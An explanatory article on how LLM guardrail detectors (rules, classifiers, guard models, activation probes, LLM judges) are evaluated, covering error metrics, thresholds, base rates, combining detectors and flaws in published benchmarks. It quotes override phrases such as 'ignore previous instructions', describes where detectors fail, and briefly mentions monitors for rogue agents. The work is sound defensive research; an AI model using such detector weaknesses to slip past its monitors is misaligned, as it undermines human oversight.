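# Testing LLM guardrail detectors singly, in combination and against a language model judge

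## What a guardrail detector is and how its errors are counted

A guardrail detector is a program that reads the text going into or out of a large language model (LLM), or an action proposed by an LLM-driven agent, and flags attacks and policy violations. Companies use detectors because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some of them. When a detector flags something, the surrounding system can refuse the request, replace the answer with a stock reply, hold the action for human review, or just log the event. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, treats a guardrail as a function that takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". Testing a detector means running it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. The count depends on what the detector is supposed to catch, where its operator sets the threshold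 for flagging, how rare attacks are, and who supplied the answers.

### Five kinds of detector

Pattern rules are the simplest kind of detector. AgentTrust, a program that checks agents' actions before they run, has 174 default rules. Each is a regular expression, a template that matches certain strings of text, and AgentTrust applies them to the text of a proposed action, such as a database command. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests this rule set alongside several LLMs. Rules take very little compute to run, and anyone can see why one fired by reading it, but they match only the wording their writers anticipated.

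A small trained classifier learns patterns from labelled examples. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, built one by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3, a compact pretrained text model, on about 27,000 prompts, 53% of them attacks. Their classifier takes a single string and returns a score between 0 and 1. Classifiers like this usually check the prompt before it reaches the protected model, though agent developers also use them to check the text that tools return.

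Guard models are LLMs fine-tuned on a safety policy. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller LLMs, on synthetic data that follow a written "constitution" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier assesses the prompt, then continues to assess the exchange as the protected model generates its response, because some answers look harmless without the question.

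A probe reads no text at all. It is a small model that takes as input the protected model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The plainest version, a linear probe, averages a weighted sum over the $n$ tokens of the input and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$:

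$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j, \qquad \text{flag if } \sigma(f+b) > \tau$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The protected model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probe is over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the LLM classifiers they compared it with. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe.

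The last kind is a prompted judge, a general-purpose LLM instructed to decide whether an input is an attack or a violation. Kramár and colleagues append the user's text to a fixed detection prompt, send both to a Gemini model and parse the reply. Yang's judges receive an agent's proposed tool call, rate it on five dimensions of risk and return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. An operator can place a judge anywhere that text passes, if the delay and cost are acceptable. Guard models and prompted judges are not always clearly distinct. *Guardrails*, a catalogue in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists several safety classifiers that grade text against any written policy the user supplies, much as a prompted judge does.

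### Where detectors sit and what they look for

The obvious places for a detector in a chatbot are the prompt and the response, but an agent has more. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail framework for single-agent and multi-agent systems, intercepts user inputs, tool registrations, tool calls, tool results, and the agent's responses. It runs separate detectors for injected instructions in the user's turn, injected instructions in a tool's result, and tool calls with side effects that the user's intent does not support. These detectors perform different tests on different text, so a good score on one is little evidence that the others work well.

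The same goes for the kind of attack. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training, to get content that the model has learned to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text reaches the model alongside the instructions of an application or a user and overrides them, because the model fails to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Direct injection arrives in the user's own prompt, and indirect injection arrives in outside material such as a web page or an email. Another *SoK* (security researchers' label for a paper that systematises a field), published in 2026 on the PIAtlas catalogue of injection attacks, gives cases that separate the two. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. A manipulative story told to a model with no developer instructions is a jailbreak, because there is nothing to inject into. Harmful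 content is a third target, and a blunt request for something dangerous violates the policy without attacking anything.

Not everybody draws these lines in the same place. Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, while OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of injection. The distinction matters in practice. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that an agent can be secure against jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct injection, because the injected task may be one that the safety training permits. Detectors show the same gap. Shire and Kim found that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, two of Meta's broader safety classifiers, caught 37% and 42% of the injections in a test set. I think those figures reflect the mismatch in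 targets more than the classifiers' quality at the job Meta built them for.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A yes-or-no test on a case with a known answer can end in four ways.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful case | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Harmless case | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

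The usual rates are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1-\text{recall}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall and the miss rate are calculated from harmful cases only, and the false-alarm rate from harmless cases only. Precision depends on both, since it is the share of alerts that were raised on harmful cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low unless both are high. A keyword rule set that Shire and Kim wrote as a baseline shows why precision alone is not enough. It had perfect precision on their held-out test, but its recall was 3.5%, meaning it missed almost all the harmful cases, and its F1 was 0.067.

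Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the protected model then produces something harmful. An attack that the detector misses can therefore still fail, because the model may refuse on its own. Since the attack success rate measures the whole system, a detector that misses many attacks can look fine if the tester doesn't also measure its miss rate.

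When a detector can give more than two verdicts, the evaluator must also decide how to count the extra ones. One of Yang's judges answered "review", meaning that a human should look, on 47 of 560 actions that the agent should not have taken. Counting those 47 answers as misses instead of catches raises the judge's miss rate by 8.4 percentage points. Switching between the two ways of counting reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether someone actually reviews the escalated actions.

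### Thresholds

Most classifiers and probes return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. Shire and Kim's simple word-counting classifier gave 0.717 to a harmless prompt asking why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). It gave 0.850 to another harmless prompt, which asked for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both. Raising it to 0.9 lets both through, along with every real attack that scores below 0.9. Raising the threshold never increases the false-alarm rate and never reduces the miss rate, so a detector's error rates depend on the threshold chosen as its operating point.

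The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) compresses the curve into a number:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC lets a tester compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, including rates too high for deployment, such as blocking 40% of ordinary requests. Rules and prompted judges that return only a verdict produce a single pair of detection and false-alarm rates instead of a curve.

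Testers choose the threshold in different ways. Many leave it at the default of 0.5. Shire and Kim also picked the value that maximised F1 on a validation set. When they trained the same DeBERTa model five times, changing only the random seed, that value ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 with almost no change in F1. So a threshold does not carry over even between copies of one detector. Another approach is to fix the false-alarm rate and report recall at that rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors on agents' tool outputs, reports recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, but acknowledges that it set the threshold on the same harmless outputs it then tested on. This makes the detectors look better than they would in use, where an operator has to set the threshold in advance.

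### Why rare attacks ruin precision

A detector that most people would call excellent can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, 0.1% of them attacks, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Of the 10,940 alerts, 950 are real, so precision is 8.7%.

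*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict an agent's misconduct, uses the general formula, which for a base rate $\pi$ (the share of harmful cases) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Here is the same detector at four base rates:

| Base rate | True alerts per million | False alerts per million | Precision | F1 |
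|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |

Recall, false-alarm rate and AUC are the same in every row. Test sets tend to look like the top row, with about as many attacks as harmless prompts, while live traffic presumably looks more like the bottom row. Shire and Kim did this calculation for their DeBERTa classifier, which has an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data, and found that precision falls from 89% at nine harmless prompts per attack to 7% at 999.

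Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision in the bottom row only to 9.1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to drop to about 0.095%. This is close to the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues set for their first classifiers, measured on a public collection of chat logs. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), with 90% recall and a 0.1% base rate, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%.

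A reported precision therefore means little without its base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that depart from their instructions, reports about 60% precision for an LLM judge "at realistic base rates". It uses a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue cases in its own test set. With the same recall (95.4%) and false-alarm rate (5.6%) at a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 1.7%. I doubt that 8.1% is realistic for any deployed agent, but that is an empirical question.

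The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per tool result or per task. An agent may read twenty tool results in one task. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per result and errors are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm.

### Combining several detectors

Operators often run more than one detector, and then need a rule for turning several outputs into one decision. The common rules are:

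- Any one fires: the stack flags a case if at least one detector does.
- Majority: the stack flags a case if more than half of the detectors do.
- Weighted score: the stack adds up the detectors' scores, each with its own weight, and applies one threshold to the sum.
- Cascade: a cheap detector reads everything and decides which cases a costlier one sees.

If a stack of detectors flags an input whenever any one of them does, it misses an attack only when every detector misses it, but it raises a false alarm whenever any detector does. Combining detectors reduces misses less when they tend to miss the same attacks.

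Cascades come in two designs. Cunningham and colleagues pass only the exchanges that the first stage flags, around 10% of traffic, to the second stage. Both stages must agree to block an exchange, so the first stage can have a high false-alarm rate, but the second stage cannot catch anything the first one misses. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold go through, the probe alone flags those above the upper one, and only the uncertain cases in between go to an LLM.

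### Judges and graders

Language models do two jobs in this field. A judge is a detector, and a tester scores it in the same way as the rules, classifiers and probes it competes with. A grader works after the fact and supplies the labels or outcome scores against which the tester measures detectors. AI Evals FAQ's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* makes a similar distinction from an engineering perspective. Guardrails run while a request is being handled and have a few milliseconds to act, whereas evaluators run later, often in batches, and block nothing. Terms in the literature don't always follow this distinction. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the name JUDGE for a function that does the grader's job of determining whether a response counted as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues keep the two jobs separate. Their classifiers do the blocking, and separate LLM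 calls use a rubric of harmful detail to score each response that attackers obtained.

A model that labels the test set and is also scored against those labels can score higher than a more accurate detector. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts are attacks. A model acting as judge catches 40 of the attacks, misses 10 that have unusual wording, and flags 5 harmless prompts that mention hacking, so its true recall is 80% and its true false-alarm rate is 10%. If the same model also labels the test set and misreads the same 15 prompts in the same way, the 45 prompts it flags are labelled as the attacks, and it scores 100% recall with no false alarms. A perfect detector would flag the 50 real attacks, but only 40 of those are labelled as attacks, so it would score a recall of 89% (40 of 45) and a false-alarm rate of 18% (10 of 55).

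Real models would agree less than this, because a grader usually has a different prompt, may see the response as well as the request, and can answer differently on a second run. The bias still favours the judge wherever it and the grader make the same mistakes, and high agreement between them is no evidence that they don't. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compared 21 models as evaluators, found that raw agreement overstated their chance-corrected ability to tell cases apart by 33 to 41 percentage points. Part of the reason is that, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes, models that nearly always answer "safe" will nearly always agree.

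Human labels are the obvious remedy. For one of the three sets of agent actions in Yang's study, an LLM had helped to construct the cases, so an independent annotator relabelled all 224 without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched on 193 cases, and the researchers discarded the other 31. This protects the scores from errors that only one labeller made, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases, where detectors would have been most likely to disagree.

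## Tests of one detector on labelled prompts

Most published error rates for guardrail detectors come from running a single detector on prompts with known labels. This experiment requires few resources, and anyone with the same prompts can repeat it. However, the same detector's accuracy can differ by more than 50 percentage points between two sets of prompts, and the tester's choice of prompts, threshold and labels accounts for much of the difference.

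### The experiment step by step

The tester first collects harmful prompts, usually from public collections of jailbreaks and injections, and harmless ones, usually from chat logs or sets of ordinary instructions. The tester then needs to remove duplicates, because the detector may have memorised any test prompt that also appears in its training data. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates within and across their datasets in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an IBM comparison of 15 defences. In *GATE AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) also searched for near-duplicates by comparing five-character fragments of text, but used the result only as a side check on their headline scores. Neither method catches a prompt that has been thoroughly paraphrased.

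Testers normally take the labels for public prompts from the dataset, so every prompt in a jailbreak collection counts as harmful. New prompts need annotators to label them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports that expert annotators of 145 new prompts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

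The threshold should come from separate data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, split a pool of 992 prompts into 694 for training, 149 for validation and 149 for testing. They picked the threshold with the best macro-F1 on the validation prompts and froze it before scoring anything else. (Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with attacks as the class to find and one with harmless prompts as the class to find.)

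Guard models answer in text, which a program has to turn into a verdict. The wording of the instructions around the prompt can also affect accuracy. When Young tried seven instruction templates on five models, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by one point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Two of the ten models Young tested sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

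A detector's miss rate can depend heavily on how the surrounding system handles unreadable answers. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B gave the right verdict on 49.9% of harmful prompts but let only 12.5% through. The other 38% or so presumably produced no readable verdict. The miss rate would then be 12.5% if the system blocks those prompts and about 50% if it lets them pass.

Finally, the tester reports both error rates with confidence intervals. Young used a bootstrap, which draws 1,445 results with replacement from the original 1,445, recomputes the accuracy, repeats this 10,000 times and keeps the middle 95% of the values. A bootstrap breaks down when a detector makes no errors, since every resample is then free of errors as well. With zero false alarms among $n$ harmless prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit $p$ on the false-alarm rate solves

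$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Only 40 of Akinrele and Gowda's 149 test prompts are harmless. A detector that raises no false alarms on those 40 could still have a false-alarm rate of 7%. It takes about 300 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling the test prompts, but training also adds variation. Akinrele and Gowda trained each of their detectors on three resampled versions of the training pool. On one test set, their DeBERTa classifier's recall at a 5% false-alarm rate averaged 60% across the three versions, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

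To compare two detectors on the same prompts, Young used McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt that both got right or both got wrong:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of prompts that only detector A classified correctly, and $c$ is the number that only detector B classified correctly. Comparing every pair of the ten models takes 45 tests, so Young corrected for multiple comparisons by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011.

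### Ten guard models on old and new prompts

Young's study is a large example of this design. It covers ten publicly available guard models and 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories, 935 of them harmful and 510 harmless. Of the prompts, 1,300 come from public datasets, and the other 145 were new. Here are six of the ten models, with the percentage of prompts each classified correctly:

| Model | All prompts | Harmful | Harmless | Public | New |
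|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 | 77.1 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 | 49.9 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 | 21.8 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Qwen3Guard-8B has the highest overall accuracy, 85.3% (95% interval 83.4% to 87.1%). However, overall accuracy is a poor summary of performance here because 64.7% of the prompts are harmful. A program that flagged every prompt would match that figure and score higher than seven of the ten models.

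Accuracy falls sharply from public to new prompts, by 57.2 points for Qwen3Guard-8B. Some of the falls in the table arise because the new set has a smaller share of harmless prompts. By Young's stated totals, they make up 38% of the public set and only 7% of the new one. (The listed sources actually add up to 1,545 prompts, so these shares are uncertain.) A model that rarely flags anything gets nearly all harmless prompts right, so its accuracy drops when there are fewer of them, even if it catches the same share of attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy falls by 26 points, but working back from the totals, its recall is 21% or 22% on the public attacks and between 19% and 27% on the new ones, so it catches about the same share of both. The same arithmetic gives Qwen3Guard-8B a recall of about 90% on public attacks and between 29% and 36% on new ones, so it does catch a much smaller share of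 the new attacks.

Young suggests contamination as a possible cause, meaning that the models were trained on the public test prompts or close copies of them. This is plausible, since Goehausen and Sousa think the well-known injection datasets "almost certainly appear" in the pretraining data of any modern detector built on a foundation model, including their own.

However, the new prompts are also harder. JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, contains blunt requests for harmful things, whereas many of the new prompts put the request in a believable professional setting. In one, somebody claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, and a reasonable human moderator might let that through. The prompt writer expected such framings to succeed, which Young acknowledges as a possible bias. Public prompts vary a lot in difficulty too, so being public does not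 by itself make a prompt easy to catch. Averaged over all the models, the miss rate was between 8% and 24% on JailbreakBench's categories but about 45% on two public collections of jailbreaks.

Separating memorisation from difficulty would require new prompts written in the same blunt style as the old ones. If recall fell on those prompts, memorisation would be the likely cause of the original gap, and if it held up, difficulty would be. Young's new set includes only ten direct requests for dangerous help, too few to settle the matter, and Young agrees that the gap does not prove contamination. Greater difficulty very probably explains some of the fall. Contamination may also explain some of it, but the results can be explained without it.

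Young concludes that the size of the gap should be the primary measure of a guard model, ahead of accuracy. That seems wrong, because random guessing would produce no gap, and the two models with the smallest gaps, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, are mediocre on the public prompts. Recall on new attacks at a stated false-alarm rate would be a better measure, but a set with ten harmless prompts has too few to estimate that rate.

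### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

Young ran every model with its default settings, so the table above mixes two things: how well a model ranks prompts by risk, and where its developer happened to set the bar for flagging. Goehausen and Sousa tried to be more explicit about the second. Their company's detector, Gate, returns a score, and they tested it on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They trained it five times, each time on four-fifths of the data, and scored the remaining fifth, so that no version scored a prompt it had trained on. They then applied one threshold to all 16 benchmarks, and report the pooled results for two choices of that threshold:

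| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 with at most 1% false alarms | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Best F1 without a limit | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

The looser threshold has the higher F1, mostly because about 73% of the test prompts are attacks. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 84.4% on this mix. With so few harmless prompts, quadrupling the false-alarm rate barely affects F1. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, precision would be 8.7% at the stricter threshold and 2.3% at the looser one. The looser threshold would raise recall by 3.5 percentage points but give the operator more than four times as many false alerts.

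Detectors should be tested at a single threshold because an operator does not know which benchmark a request resembles. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset can raise the scores. In Goehausen and Sousa's tests, Gate's F1 on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, is 80.2% at the common threshold and 91.9% at one chosen for that dataset. On ILION-Bench, whose prompts have an unusual role-playing structure, it rises from 74.6% to 83.6%, but with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. Tuning per dataset would hide that the same detector score means different things on different kinds of text. The common threshold is too strict for these two datasets, so an operator who uses it will miss attacks that the tuned thresholds catch.

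Retuning a detector's threshold can also change which detector scores higher. On ILION-Bench, Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, has a published F1 of 80.9%. Gate scores lower than that at the common threshold, but reaches 83.9% when Goehausen and Sousa retune it to match Lakera's 29.5% false-alarm rate on that dataset. Matching false-alarm rates is a fair way to compare how well detectors rank prompts, but few operators would run either product at a setting that blocks almost a third of harmless requests. Goehausen and Sousa also acknowledge that the retuned figures are slightly too high because they used the test prompts to set the threshold.

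The headline figures also call for caution. Goehausen and Sousa describe searching for the 1% threshold on the same held-out predictions that produce the final scores, but elsewhere they write that the threshold came from separate validation data. If the first description is right, the search was bound to produce the 1.0% figure, so it isn't an independent measurement. With over 3,000 harmless prompts, the resulting bias is probably small. A bigger issue is that Gate trained on other prompts from the same benchmarks, so 97.4% measures its performance on familiar kinds of text. When Goehausen and Sousa left one benchmark out of training at a time and tested Gate on it, the score for ILION-Bench was well below the average.

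The individual training runs give another reason not to read too much into a threshold. The threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the five runs, while F1 on the held-out prompts stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. This looks more like the instability Shire and Kim found between random seeds than the tight clustering Goehausen and Sousa describe. In Shire and Kim's work, F1 was nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, so it could not be used to choose a single best one.

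### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts the tester picks. Ordinary conversation is easy to classify correctly. Harmless prompts that contain the vocabulary of an attack are harder, such as a question about how "ignore previous instructions" works. Akinrele and Gowda describe NotInject, a benchmark by Li and Liu, as a test of this kind. It has 339 harmless prompts with trigger words such as "ignore" and "system".

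On NotInject, Gate raises false alarms on 2.7% of the prompts and Lakera Guard on 12.4%. Gate's pooled rate is 1.0%. The set is small, so these rates are quite uncertain. Gate's 2.7% is about nine prompts, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 5%.

WildGuard's false-alarm rate varies widely with the harmless prompts used to test it. It wrongly flagged 8.2% of the harmless prompts in Young's study, which were nearly all ordinary conversations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged 75% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. An operator's false-alarm rate depends on how much of its traffic resembles each set. For example, a security company's users will ask about attacks far more often than a bakery's.

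A detector can get a perfect score on a set of only harmless prompts, such as NotInject, by never flagging anything. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject in Goehausen and Sousa's comparison, handling 99.7% of the prompts correctly. In the same comparison, its F1 on 380 cases from ILION-Bench was 0.011, so it can have caught at most two attacks. It may well be good at detecting the harmful content that Meta trained it to find, but its NotInject score is no evidence that it can tell an injection from a harmless question about injections.

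Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark that penalises detectors for missing violations. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law and education, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules. Loosely aligned language models then wrote examples that break each rule, and further prompting turned these into harmless counterparts on the same topic. Both examples in a pair mention the same sensitive matters, so a detector that reacts only to the topic will flag both or neither.

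Of the 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested, three had a recall of 0% in finance: Azure Content Safety, OpenAI's text moderation service and ShieldGemma-2B. A detector that flags no violations probably has a false-alarm rate at or near zero too, so a ranking by false alarms alone would put it at the top. Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the violations in the same finance prompts. The three probably failed because their developers designed them for other harms, as ShieldGemma-2B had a recall of 40% in cybersecurity.

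Recall can mislead in the opposite way. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 44.6% of the finance violations, which sounds much better than nothing. But precision follows from F1 and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1\cdot\text{recall}}{2\cdot\text{recall}-F_1}$$

The detector's recall and its F1 of 46.9% imply a precision of about 49%. If half the prompts in the finance set are harmful, as the pairing of examples implies, flagging prompts at random would do just as well. The detector's recall is between 43% and 54% in every domain of the benchmark, which also fits a detector whose output depends little on the content of the prompt.

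### When the test prompts come from somewhere else

A detector that does well on held-out prompts from its own training sources may do badly on others. Akinrele and Gowda tested this by training several detectors on one pool of jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts, then scoring them on a held-out part of that pool and on three other sets. The threshold stayed where the validation data had put it. They fine-tuned DeBERTa and RoBERTa, another compact text model. The word-count model is a simple classifier that sees only which words and word pairs a prompt contains, weighted by how rare they are. The figures are macro-F1, averaged over three training runs:

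| Test prompts | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Injections and NotInject's harmless prompts | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| A larger standard injection benchmark | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best detector changes from one set to the next. The crude word-count model is the worst on familiar prompts but the best on the set with NotInject. On the standard injection benchmark, RoBERTa and DeBERTa each caught only about 10% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even these recall figures are optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda read them off the test set's own ROC curve instead of using the frozen threshold.

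They also ran LLM Guard, an open-source scanner, without retraining it. It scored 0.72 on the standard injection benchmark, close to the best of their own detectors, but 0.45 on the set with NotInject. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught a third of the attacks in the standard benchmark but only one in 339 in the set with NotInject.

The word-count model may have scored well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. All the attacks in that test set come from one dataset and all the harmless prompts from another, so any difference in wording between the two datasets also separates the classes. Akinrele and Gowda found that adding hand-written flags for phrases such as references to system prompts cut the model's macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.62, presumably because NotInject's harmless prompts contain many of those phrases.

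Sadhu and colleagues made the same check on 14 public benchmarks by training a word-count model on each. Word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.957 on AIReg-Bench, which has labels from human experts, and 0.982 on DynaBench. Both benchmarks are meant to test whether a text breaks a given rule, but the word-count model's input did not include the rule. When they instead trained the model on DynaBench's separate training set, it did little better than chance on the test set, so the word patterns that predicted the labels were specific to that test set. Running a word-count baseline takes minutes, and a score that does not beat it is weak evidence that a detector responds to what makes a text an attack.

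Testing a detector on prompts from new sources can also lower its precision far more than its AUC or recall. In Zizzo and colleagues' comparison, a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on familiar sources and 0.976 on new ones. Its recall fell from 96% to 91%, while its precision fell from 97.8% to 53.3%. The false-alarm rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, by calculation from the published counts, and the share of harmful prompts dropped from 16% to 3.5%. Neither change alone would have lowered precision so far. It would have been about 86% with the new error rates and the old share of harmful prompts, and about 89% with the old error rates and the new share.

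Such small classifiers kept up with much larger LLM-based defences on prompts from new sources. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public datasets cover the range of real jailbreaks well enough, and a small classifier will do, or they do not, and nobody can yet use them to show that the larger models generalise better.

### When the detector answers a different question

Some of the worst results in this literature come from mismatched questions rather than hard prompts. A guard model comes with a template, which fixes the wording of the question it has to answer about a text. If the tester labelled the texts by a different question, the scores measure the mismatch between the two questions.

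Sadhu and colleagues ran several detectors on LLM-LAT and SORRY-Bench, two datasets that pair requests with responses and label whether each response complied or refused. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.331 on LLM-LAT and 0.255 on SORRY-Bench. A general-purpose 8B model used as a judge had 0.129 and 0.397. Random guessing gives 0.5, so both did worse than chance on both datasets. The AUC of 0.129 means that when a refusal was compared with a compliant response, the judge ranked the refusal as more harmful 87% of the time. To be wrong that consistently, it must have been picking up something about the text.

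This happened because the question in the templates was about the prompt or "the request", not about whether the response complied with it. If every request is harmful, the answer cannot separate compliance from refusal. The scores may have fallen below 0.5 because a refusal suggests that the request was bad, though Sadhu and colleagues do not test this. A HarmBench classifier that scores the request and response together had an AUC above 0.999 on LLM-LAT and 0.775 on SORRY-Bench.

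The position of the text in the template has a similar effect. Sadhu and colleagues gave WildGuard the same professional-advice cases from another benchmark, TRIDENT, once in the slot for a user's prompt and once in the slot for a model's response. Its AUC rose from 0.512 in the prompt slot to 0.874 in the response slot for the finance cases, and from 0.599 to 0.967 for the medical cases. A tester who tried only the prompt slot would have reported that WildGuard did little better than chance on these cases.

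A detector can also score badly on one question because its threshold was set for another. On OmniCompliance, a set of cases about legal and platform rules, Qwen3Guard usually ranks violations above permitted cases (AUC 0.908), but at its default threshold it catches only 8% of the violations and its F1 is 0.158. When Sadhu and colleagues reset only the threshold, using ten labelled pairs of cases from the same domain, F1 rose to 0.766.

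The label in a compliance test depends on a rule, but a detector may respond to whether the case sounds bad instead of whether it breaks the rule. No template or threshold fixes this. To test for it, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases. In one set, the first rule allows a bank to apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below \$1,000 for retail customers and below \$5,000 for institutions, and the second rule swaps the two limits. Both cases describe a dormant account holding \$2,500, one retail and one institutional. Each case breaks one rule and satisfies the other, so neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the label.

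Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which never receive the rule, were at chance on these 800 combinations, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.52. Latent Policy Guard, which takes a written policy as input, reached 0.535. An 8B judge got 0.507 when it had to answer in a single word. It got 0.849 on a sample of 160 combinations when it could reason step by step first, so the task is solvable. The problem had not shown up on ordinary benchmarks such as OmniCompliance, where Latent Policy Guard has an AUC of 0.943.

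### What one detector's error rates leave out

Separate error rates for two detectors don't show how much adding the second would help an operator who already runs the first. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 82% of the harmful prompts and WildGuard-7B flagged 78%. A combination that flags a prompt whenever either detector does could have a recall as low as 82%, if WildGuard catches nothing that Qwen3Guard misses, or as high as 100%, if the two never miss the same prompt.

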